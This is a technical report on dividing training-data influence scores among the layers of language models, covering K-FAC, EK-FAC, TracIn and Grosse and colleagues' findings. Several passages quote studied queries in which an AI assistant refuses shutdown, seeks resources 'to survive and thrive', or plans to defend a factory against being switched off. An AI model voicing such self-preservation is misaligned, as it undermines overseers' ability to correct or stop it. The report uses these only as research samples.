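# Splitting training-data influence scores by network layer

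## Influence scores and the parts of a network

Research on training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. One of its main tools is the influence score, which estimates how much a measured output of the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Common ways of computing the score produce a sum with one term per layer of the network. Researchers have read those terms as showing where in the network the example acted, and so which weights carry what the model learned from it.

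Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed such scores for language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one query (a prompt together with its completion), a person asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, saying "I would prefer to continue existing and learning". For the largest model, the highest-scoring training text was a science-fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 texts all shared short runs of words with the query but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about a coalition government in Israel. If the Hal passage made the refusal more likely, it did so by changing some of the 52 billion weights,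 and researchers split the score by layer to find out which.

### Weights, gradients and layers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the sum, over all positions in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. A training example therefore acts on the model only through its gradient, and because each entry belongs to a particular weight, it makes sense to ask which parts of the network the example acted on.

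Most current language models are transformers. In their survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a transformer as a stack of components that all add to one running sum. An embedding table turns each token into a vector. At each position this vector starts the sum, known as the residual stream, and layer $\ell$ adds two terms to it:

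$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has made its addition.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, the only components that move information between positions. Each head computes how much to draw from each position in the text so far and adds a mixture of information from them in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Grosse and colleagues computed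 influence for the MLP weights alone and treated attention and embedding weights as fixed, on the grounds that MLPs hold most of a transformer's weights and that earlier work had traced factual knowledge to them. Their layer terms therefore contain no information about changes to attention heads.

In the lowest layers, the residual stream holds little more than the embedding of the current token. By the top, only the output layer remains, so the stream's vector must already be in a form that one matrix can turn into next-token scores. At each position, the gradient for an MLP matrix is the product of two vectors, the activations entering the matrix and the error signal coming back from the loss. Texts that use the same words have similar activations near the bottom, and texts where the same word comes next have similar error signals near the top. In the middle layers, neither vector is tied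 as directly to a particular word.

### The influence formula

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) sorts attribution methods into those that retrain and those that estimate the effect from gradients. Retraining a large language model once per document would take too much compute, so work on such models relies on gradients. The standard estimate comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

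The estimate begins with a counterfactual. Training minimises the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ over $N$ examples, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ amounts to deleting it. The best weights depend on $\epsilon$, and the derivation finds their rate of change with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$.

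1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$.
2. Differentiating this equation at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta) = 0$. The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the average loss and so describes how the loss bends as weights change. Solving, $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m,\theta)$.
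3. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. By the chain rule, $f$ changes at the rate $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m,\theta)$.

Write $q = -\nabla f$ for the query gradient and $r = \nabla L(z_m,\theta)$ for the training gradient. The influence score is then

$$\mathcal{I} = q^\top H^{-1} r$$

Throughout this report, as in Grosse and colleagues' work, a positive score means that giving the training example more weight makes the completion more likely. Koh and Liang instead track the change in loss on a test example, so a helpful training example has a negative score in their tables.

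The inverse Hessian rescales the training gradient according to how much a change of weights would hurt the loss on the other training points, which Koh and Liang call their "resistance". An example moves the model little in directions where that loss would rise sharply, meaning the curvature is high, and a lot in directions where it would barely change. Koh and Liang showed the effect with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore overlap. With it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

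How an influence score divides among weights depends on the curvature matrix as well as on the gradients. Suppose a network has two weights, A and B, and both gradients are $(1, 1)$. If the curvature is 10 for A and 0.1 for B, with no curvature linking the two, the score is $1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1$. Weight B contributes 99% of this score, even though the entries for A and B are equal in both gradients.

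### Networks that have not finished training

The derivation assumes a single best setting of the weights and a training run that reaches it. Neural networks meet neither condition. Many settings fit the data equally well, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions and $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, and at that point the loss may curve downwards in some directions. $H$ then has negative eigenvalues, and the formula no longer describes movement towards a minimum.

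Researchers deal with this by swapping in a different curvature matrix. The Gauss-Newton matrix is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

where $J_i$ records how the network's outputs on example $i$ change with the weights, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. It leaves out the curvature of the network's own input-output function. For the usual losses $H_i$ never has negative eigenvalues, and it follows that $G$ has none either: for any direction $v$, the quantity $v^\top G v$ is an average of terms $(J_i v)^\top H_i (J_i v)$, each at least zero. Zeros can remain, so researchers add a small positive number $\lambda$, the damping, along the diagonal. The resulting matrix always has an inverse, and the score becomes

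$$\mathcal{I} = q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} r$$

Damping shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions most. In the toy case, a damping of 10 cuts weight B's share of the score from 99% to about two thirds.

With these changes the score no longer estimates the result of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it does estimate and named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Start from the weights $\theta^s$ at which training stopped, converged or not, and find the weights that minimise

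$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(y_i(\theta), y_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises any departure from the outputs $y_i(\theta^s)$ that the network already gives on its training data. It measures the departure by the Bregman divergence $D_i$, which is the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones. The middle term is the extra weight on the example, and the last term keeps the network's weights near $\theta^s$. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the minimum lies at $\theta^s$, so the objective makes sense even for a network that is not fully trained. The minimum's response to a small $\epsilon$ is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton score. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the score as an exact influence on a different object.

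Bae and colleagues then measured how far the PBRF is from retraining. They deleted random training examples one at a time from small image classifiers and compared the change in test loss predicted by influence scores with the change under the PBRF and under retraining. For a multilayer perceptron, the correlation was 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with retraining that started from the trained weights, and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. Across five architectures, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 with the PBRF and never above 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Agreement on the ranking of examples, which is what most users of influence scores look at, was sometimes weaker (0.52 for one of the convolutional networks). In a two-layer transformer, most of the gap between scores and retraining came from stopping training before convergence.

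Koh and Liang had earlier reported a much better match with retraining, a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not converged. But agreement was easier to reach in their test because the network had only 2,616 weights, they started the retraining from the trained weights, and they checked only the 100 examples with the largest scores.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. Two training runs on identical data produce different models, and Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that deleting one example shifts the distribution of possible models too little to detect with a few retraining runs. They also derive the influence formula without assuming a single minimum. They differentiate the final weights through every step of training and show that, as training gets longer, the result converges to the influence formula plus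 a component in directions where the loss is flat. This holds if the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles into a local minimum. On a small regression task, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The theorem supports the formula only in the limit of long training, and large language models stop short of that limit.

Researchers still treat the PBRF as the target to match. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a paper on the joint influence of many examples, uses it as the reference for its evaluation. The PBRF's main weakness for locating what a model has learned is that it is local. It describes a small change to the trained weights that keeps the rest of the model's behaviour nearly fixed. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of a model's internal representations. A document that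 helped form a mechanism early in training could therefore get a low score in every layer when scores are computed at the end of training.

### TracIn, a score without curvature

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took a different route and followed the training run itself. One step on example $z_m$ with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z_m)$, and to first order this lowers the loss on the query $z_q$ by $\eta\, \nabla L(z_m)\cdot\nabla L(z_q)$. Their method, TracIn, adds up these products over the steps that used the example. Replaying every step costs too much, so in practice they sum over a handful of saved checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers store as training proceeds:

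$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_m, z_q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)$$

A positive value means the example helped. In a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate of how a single training step changes the loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so most of the doubt about the method concerns its use of a few checkpoints.

TracIn also defines influence differently. It attributes the fall in loss between the start and end of training to individual training examples, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of changing the dataset. Pruthi and colleagues give the case of a training set that contains near-copies of the same example. Deleting one copy changes almost nothing, but the copies together did shape the model, and TracIn assigns influence to each of them.

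The formula has no curvature matrix. A product of gradients is already a sum over individual weights, so it splits by layer without any approximation. In the toy case, with a single checkpoint, weights A and B would each get half the score. The same two gradients have now given splits of 1 to 99, about 1 to 2, and 1 to 1.

### Three questions about one score

The total score measures which data mattered, for example whether the Hal passage or the text about bishops did more to make the refusal likely. Which weights the data changed is a separate question about the update that the passage caused. A third question is which weights compute the behaviour. This concerns the finished model, and one could investigate it without knowing the training data.

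In interpretability research, Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. They use "circuit" to mean a subgraph of the network's components, such as particular attention heads and MLP layers, that describes a mechanism. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on its components and observing whether the behaviour changes.

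The weights that change during training can differ from the weights the model uses to produce an answer. Suppose a model already has attention heads that carry a country's name to the position where it must predict the capital. Training on a new document about an obscure country might then change mostly MLP weights. Because the heads would hardly change, a split of the document's influence score could assign them almost nothing, even though they help produce the answer.

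People read layer terms as evidence about computation because each term contains the query gradient as well as the training gradient. A layer therefore gets a large term only if the completion's probability is sensitive to that layer's weights. But a gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes in the weights, not the effect of removing a component.

Researchers disagree about whether splitting influence scores by layer shows where a document changed the model or where the model computes the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues describe their own split in both ways. In their introduction they present it as insight into "where knowledge is stored in the network", which concerns the finished model, but in their methods section they refer to the parts "involved in learning particular types of information", which concerns the update. They obtained the split by ignoring curvature between layers,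 and found that the middle layers linked texts by theme.

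## How an influence score is divided among layers

Grosse and colleagues obtained their layer split as a by-product of an approximation they needed anyway. For a model with 52 billion weights, the curvature matrix $G$ in the score $q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r$ has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Earlier work avoided storing the matrix by solving for $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$ iteratively. This can take thousands of steps for every query, and each step takes about as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead replaced $G$ with a simpler matrix that they could fit once and reuse. This matrix leaves out curvature between layers, so the score becomes a sum of one term per layer.

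### Setting cross-layer curvature to zero

Sort the weights by layer, so that $q_\ell$ and $r_\ell$ are the parts of the query and training gradients that belong to layer $\ell$. The damped curvature matrix becomes a grid of blocks, one for each pair of layers. If $B$ is its inverse, divided in the same way, the score is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i^\top B_{ij}\, r_j$$

Terms with $i=j$ involve a single layer. In the other terms, the training gradient in layer $j$ changes the weights of layer $i$ because curvature links the two layers, and that change affects the query. The formula does not determine which of the two layers to credit for such a term.

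The block-diagonal approximation sets every block of $G$ that links different layers to zero. To invert a matrix of this form, it is enough to invert each diagonal block separately, so $B_{ij}=0$ whenever $i\neq j$. What remains is

$$\mathcal{I} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} q_\ell^\top\,(\hat G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\, r_\ell$$

where $\hat G_\ell$ is the approximate curvature block for layer $\ell$. Dividing a layer's term by the total gives its layer share. The term is also the score the example would get if training could change only that layer. Researchers still make this approximation: *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats cross-layer curvature as zero and inverts one block per layer.

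In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) made the case for dropping the links while looking for a faster way to train networks. They argued that the inverse of the curvature matrix is close to block-diagonal. They did not claim this of the matrix itself, and it was not true in their example. Their curvature matrix is a covariance matrix of gradients, so each row of its inverse gives, up to scale, the best linear prediction of one gradient entry from all the others. Other entries from the same layer should help most with this prediction. Entries from adjacent layers should come next, because backpropagation computes a layer's gradient from its neighbours.

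In a small digit classifier, the inverse had roughly this structure, and the block-diagonal version approximated it reasonably well. Keeping the links between adjacent layers gave a significantly better approximation, even within the diagonal blocks. Those blocks determine the layer terms, so ignoring the links between two adjacent layers changes each layer's own term as well as removing the terms they share. The argument is weaker for transformers, where every layer reads from a residual stream that all earlier layers have added to. Distant layers might be as useful for prediction as adjacent ones.

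### K-FAC

Even a single layer's block is too large to use directly. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. Martens and Grosse's method, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), shrinks the block by using the form of the gradient.

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns input activations $a$ into outputs $s = Wa$, and let $g$ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The gradient for $W$ is then $g a^\top$, and its entry for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $g_j a_i$. For a language model with a softmax output, each entry of the Gauss-Newton block is an average of products of two such gradient entries. The average runs over training texts, with the next token drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC approximates it by

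$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}\, g_j g_{j'}] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g_j g_{j'}]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the input covariance $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and the output covariance $S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, both computed without subtracting the mean. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, these together have two million entries. The block is now the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, in which every entry of $A$ multiplies a full copy of $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, and applying this to a gradient written as a matrix $V$ gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

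If the query and the training example each had only one token position, the layer's term without damping would be

$$(a_q^\top A^{-1} a_r)\,(g_q^\top S^{-1} g_r)$$

where the subscripts $q$ and $r$ mark the query and the training example. The term multiplies the similarity of the layer's inputs by the similarity of its error signals, after discounting whatever is common across the training data. For longer texts, it sums this product over all pairs of positions.

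K-FAC's approximation would be exact if products of activations were statistically independent of products of error signals. Martens and Grosse call it "a major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions, although the approximation captured the coarse structure of the curvature in their small network. For example, if a single weight's activation and error signal are both 1 on half the training texts and both 0 on the rest, the true curvature is $\mathbb{E}[a^2g^2]=1/2$, but K-FAC gives $1/2\times1/2=1/4$, which doubles the weight's contribution to the score.

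### A two-by-two example

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and write gradients with one row per output and one column per input. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $Q$ is the query gradient. Two training texts, X and Y, have the gradients

$$R_X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad R_Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

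Multiplying matching entries of the query and training gradients and adding them up gives a raw score of 1 for both texts. K-FAC first transforms the query gradient:

$$S^{-1}QA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Text X now scores 0.25 and text Y scores 1. X scores lower because its gradient lies along the left-hand input. That input is large across the training data (its mean square is 4), so the curvature for its weight is high. The output covariance doesn't change the scores because all the gradients are in the top row, where its value is 1. If they had all been in the bottom row, both scores would have halved.

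The same correction also changes each layer's share of a score. Suppose a second layer adds 0.25 to each text's score. The layer in the example then has a 50% share of X's score and an 80% share of Y's, even though its raw gradient products for the two texts were equal.

### What EK-FAC corrects

A curvature matrix can be described by its eigenvectors, which are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues, which are the amounts of curvature along them. In K-FAC, each eigenvalue must be an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. In the two-by-two example, the products are 4, 1, 8 and 2. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping K-FAC's directions but measuring the curvature along each one as the mean square of the gradient in that direction. This method is called eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC,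 or EK-FAC. If the measured value for the top-left weight in the example were 2 instead of 4, text X's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. For the single weight whose activation and error signal always occur together, EK-FAC recovers the true curvature of 1/2.

George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC is always at least as close to the true matrix as K-FAC, measured by the squared differences between entries. They point out that this doesn't guarantee a better inverse, which is what influence scores use. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear gain in attribution from EK-FAC's correction on GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC.

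Another reason to correct the eigenvalues is that a transformer applies the same MLP matrix at every token position, so the matrix's gradient is a sum over positions. If the contributions from $T$ positions are independent, the mean square of the sum grows like $T$, and if they are identical, it grows like $T^2$. The two cases differ by a factor of 512 for the 512-token texts used by Grosse and colleagues. They suggest that directions related to grammar are closer to the independent case, while directions related to a text's overall topic are correlated over long distances.

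No single rescaling of K-FAC would suit both grammar and topic directions. A version scaled to fit grammar would understate the curvature of topic directions and so inflate the scores of texts that share a topic with the query. This error would be serious because the method's best-known finding is that the middle layers link texts by theme. Grosse and colleagues reduced the risk by fitting $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent and then measuring the EK-FAC eigenvalues from the full gradient, summed over tokens. The curvature along each eigenvector is then right on average, but they acknowledge that the method could still miss correlations between tokens that don't line up with the eigenvectors. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) offers two versions of K-FAC for layers that reuse their weights, one for losses with a term per position,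 as in language modelling, and one for losses with a single term per input.

### The full calculation

Grosse and colleagues computed their scores as follows.

1. Fit $A$ and $S$ for each MLP weight matrix, find their eigenvectors and measure the EK-FAC eigenvalues. This happens once per model.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's log-probability and multiply each layer's part by the inverse of that layer's damped block.
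3. Compress the result to a low-rank matrix. Rank 32 caused negligible error, and it let them keep hundreds of queries in memory and share one pass over the training texts among them.
4. Compute the gradient of each candidate training text and take its product with the stored query gradients, layer by layer. The products are the layer terms, and their sum is the score.

The last step, scoring the training texts, takes the most compute. Scoring the whole corpus would take as much as training the model did, so the researchers scanned a sample of at least 10 million texts in most experiments. EK-FAC also takes a lot of memory. For a weight matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs, it stores 5.25 numbers for every weight. To fit the 52-billion-weight model, the researchers split each covariance matrix in half and ignored the links between the halves. The approximation then discards curvature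 within layers as well as between them. In a test on the 810-million-weight model, the split slightly lowered the correlation with the unsplit scores.

### Splitting the score by token

A training text's gradient is a sum over its token positions, $r_\ell=\sum_t r_{\ell,t}$, so each layer term divides further:

$$\mathcal{I}\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_\ell^\top(\hat G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1} r_{\ell,t}$$

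The result is a grid with a number for every layer at every position. This step needs no new approximation, but the numbers are easy to misread because each one measures the weight update computed at a position, not the effect of the word there. The activations at a position contain information from earlier tokens, and the error signal contains information from later ones. For example, if attention heads gather a sentence's content at its full stop, the full stop might get a high score even though removing it would change little.

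Grosse and colleagues also warn that the highlighted token is the one before the token being predicted, because the update at a position comes from predicting the next token. If a text matters because it trains the model to predict "George" in "President George Washington", the highlighted word is "President". They learned very little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative scores, and recommend using the split only to find which part of a text mattered.

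A more direct measure estimates the effect of erasing a token, either as an input or as a prediction target. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple split highlighted the word "of" in the top training text, while the erasure measures highlighted "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a target.

The researchers also used the token scores to filter their lists of texts. They excluded texts whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant to the query. They measured concentration as the square root of the sum of squared token scores, divided by the sum of their absolute values, and excluded texts that scored above 2/3. A text with its influence spread equally over two tokens would score 0.71 and be excluded, while one with three such tokens would score 0.58 and stay. The researchers don't know whether the excluded texts reflect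 errors in the method or real influence. The filter could have removed real cases of influence through a shared word, which would make the remaining lists look more thematic.

### TracIn needs no approximation to split

Because TracIn uses no curvature matrix, its layer terms add up exactly to the total score, though that score is an estimate. Each layer's term can also be split by checkpoint to show when in training the layer contributed. The choice of checkpoints affects the results. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to find mislabelled images, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one. Checkpoints saved after the model has converged add little, because the gradients are tiny by then.

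TracIn's split depends on the scale of each layer. Doubling a layer's inputs and halving its weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles that layer's gradients for both the training example and the test example, so the layer's TracIn term quadruples. In K-FAC without damping, the input covariance also quadruples and cancels the change. Martens and Grosse showed that K-FAC is essentially unaffected by a broad class of such changes.

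The larger TracIn term is still correct for plain gradient descent, because a step would have four times the effect through the rescaled layer. But optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, and Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula should change to match the optimiser. For a model trained with Adam, the plain gradient product splits exactly among the layers, but it describes steps that the training run did not take.

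### Choices behind a layer profile

A layer profile (the set of terms or shares across a network) depends on several choices by the analyst, such as which weights to include. Grosse and colleagues used only MLP weights, and adding attention weights could change every layer's share. Pruthi and colleagues often used only the last layer, which leaves no profile to examine.

Analysts also choose how to group layers, and the stage at which they do so matters. Grosse and colleagues summed layer terms into nine groups for their plots, which leaves the total score unchanged. Grouping layers before inverting the curvature matrix, however, changes the scores because it keeps the curvature links inside each group. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (Dangel, Harmeling and Hennig, 2020) describes a way to compute curvature for blocks of various sizes.

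There are several ways to approximate the curvature. The documentation for Bergson, a software library for attribution, lists six in *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, and *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) examines how much the scores improve with better approximations. K-FAC itself has many variants. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn that K-FAC is hard to implement without bugs and that existing packages often leave details undocumented.

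Damping can shift shares between layers. Grosse and colleagues gave each layer its own damping value, 0.1 times the mean of its eigenvalues. In the two-by-two example the mean is 3.75, so the damping is 0.375 and the scores of texts X and Y become 0.23 and 0.73. The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 3.2. The earlier toy network, which has curvature 10 for weight A and 0.1 for weight B, shows the effect across layers if each weight is treated as a layer. With separate damping, B keeps its 99% share of the score. A common damping value of 0.1 times the overall mean cuts B's share to about 95%, because that value is much larger relative to B's curvature than to A's. Separate damping also changes the objective that defines the PBRF, since the penalty for moving away from the trained weights differs from layer to layer.

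Texts that the model predicts badly have large gradients and can score highly for many unrelated queries. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified examples from some of their lists for this reason. Sindlinger and colleagues instead normalised the gradients, scaling them to unit length after the curvature correction, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. Scaling the whole gradient divides every layer term by the same number, so the shares for a given text and query don't change. It can still change a profile averaged over the top-scoring texts, because it changes which texts score highest. Scaling each layer separately would change the shares directly, giving a layer where the text has almost no gradient as much weight as any other.

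Finally, analysts can report layer shares or rank texts by layer-restricted scores, which use the terms from chosen layers only. The two can disagree, partly because layer terms can be negative. Here are three invented texts:

| Text | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers | Total score | Middle share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
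| R | −4 | 6 | −1 | 1 | 600% |

P has the highest total, but R ranks first when only the middle layers are counted. Q ranks last on that measure, even though all of its influence is in the middle layers. R's middle-layer share of 600% is hard to interpret because the other layers' terms cancel most of its middle-layer term.

Grosse and colleagues did both. They plotted how influence was distributed over layers for each query's top texts, and separately re-ranked texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. To save compute, they re-ranked only the 10,000 texts with the highest full scores. A text like R, with strong influence in the middle layers and opposing influence elsewhere, could have been missing from the middle-layer list because its full score was too low.

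## Layer patterns observed in large language models

In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues introduced the idea that a language model's middle layers carry themes while its lowest and highest layers carry wording. They studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Their evidence about layers fills only a few pages. They plotted layer profiles for the largest and smallest models, and re-ranked training texts for the largest using a third of its layers at a time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), states the finding most simply: the bottom and top layers capture "detailed wording information", and the middle layers generalise "at a more abstract thematic level".

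### Profiles of the largest model

For each of 50 randomly selected queries, the researchers took the 500 training texts with the highest scores and divided each score among nine groups of layers, from the lowest ninth of the network to the highest. Averaged over these 25,000 scores, the share in the 52-billion-weight model was nearly the same for all nine groups. The researchers concluded that scoring texts with the last layer alone, as much earlier work had done to save compute, would miss influence that passes through the rest of the network.

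The even average profile depends on which queries went into it, because different kinds of query had different profiles. A few queries with large scores may also dominate it. The top text scored 0.452 for a query quoting the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for one quoting Tolstoy. If the average uses raw scores, a query like the first counts about 50 times as much as one like the second.

The researchers then plotted separate profiles for 16 queries, using the top 50 texts for each. These are the patterns they describe:

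| Type of query | Example | Largest model (52 billion) | Smallest model (810 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised quotation | The opening line of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Simple fact | What water is composed of | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Arithmetic and code | A word problem about hair clips | Middle layers | No clear pattern |
| Translation | A paragraph from English into Mandarin | Middle layers | Middle layers |
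| Role-play | A plan for making paperclips | Mostly middle, some at both ends | Middle layers, with two exceptions |

For the quotations, the 100 highest-scoring texts all contained near-identical passages. For simple facts, the top 100 often contained the information needed to complete the sentence. Influence was thus concentrated in the upper layers when the training text contained the exact words that the model had to produce.

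The highest-scoring texts were different for queries with middle-layer profiles. One query was a math problem about how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. In the largest model, its top text was a worked trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of the average number of friends among four girls. A coding query contained a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The researchers had replaced the variable names in the code with single letters to remove obvious clues. One of the three highest-scoring texts was a binary search in another programming language, with ordinary variable names.

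In the role-play queries, an early version of Anthropic's assistant spoke as a dangerous AI. Asked to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent" about making paperclips, it proposed acquiring resources and defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. Almost all of the highest-scoring training texts for this query were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI.

These profiles are averages over texts, and individual texts vary a good deal. For three of the queries, Grosse and colleagues sorted the 500 most influential texts by the average depth of their influence. The influence of some texts was mainly in the lower layers, and that of others mainly in the upper layers. The researchers took this as another reason to compute influence over the whole network.

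### Re-ranking texts with a third of the layers

A profile of influence by layer doesn't show whether the highest-scoring texts differ between layers, so the researchers also ranked texts using scores from only the lower, middle or upper third of the 52-billion-parameter model. They report that scores from the middle third tended to pick out the most abstract connections, and that influence within those texts was spread over more tokens.

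They print results for two queries. The "inflation" query has the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index". In the "superintelligent" query, a person asks an assistant about its goals, and the assistant replies that it wants to become super intelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". The top texts were as follows:

| Layers used | "Inflation" | "Superintelligent" |
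| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper third | An explanation of India's Consumer Price Index | Management advice for firms that want to "survive and thrive" |
| Middle third | A list of US economic indicators, including the trade deficit and consumer confidence | An article arguing that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off |
| Lower third | A news item on US consumer prices in July 2018 | A patchwork of passages on fake video, AI-run regimes and the future of the human body |

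The management advice is the clearest case of matching by words, since it repeats a phrase from the completion exactly but has nothing to do with AI. The text from the middle third is about the same subject as the query and expresses the same idea in different words.

The other comparisons separate theme from wording less clearly, because the two mostly occur together. All three inflation texts are about economic statistics, but the ones from the upper and lower thirds discuss how governments measure inflation, so they are closer to the query's subject than the list of indicators is. Grosse and colleagues point out that the list never mentions the Consumer Price Index, but it does contain "Consumer Confidence" and "Home Price Index", which together include every word of the index's name. For the other query, the middle-layer text uses the phrase "super intelligent machines" several times,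 and the lower-layer text includes a story about an AI that moves against the rulers it served.

For the "superintelligent" query, restricting the score to middle layers didn't find anything that the full score had missed, since the paper also lists the same article as influential for the whole network, with a score of 0.088. The results for the inflation query did change. Under the full score, the top text was a set of economics questions and answers, which includes the statement that inflation "is most commonly measured using the Consumer Price Index".

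### The smallest model

The 810-million-weight model had roughly similar but less consistent profiles. Influence was still concentrated in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for translation and most role-play queries. The role-play exceptions were "superintelligent" and "trade", a query in which the assistant rejects a proposed bargain between its helpfulness and its harmlessness. Arithmetic and code had no clear pattern. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the smaller model generalises less well in these areas or doesn't understand them.

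The top texts support that suggestion. For the problem about Natalia's clips, the text shown for the small model came from a lawsuit over clips that should have stopped an elevator from falling. For the binary search, the text shown repeated the letters A, B and C.

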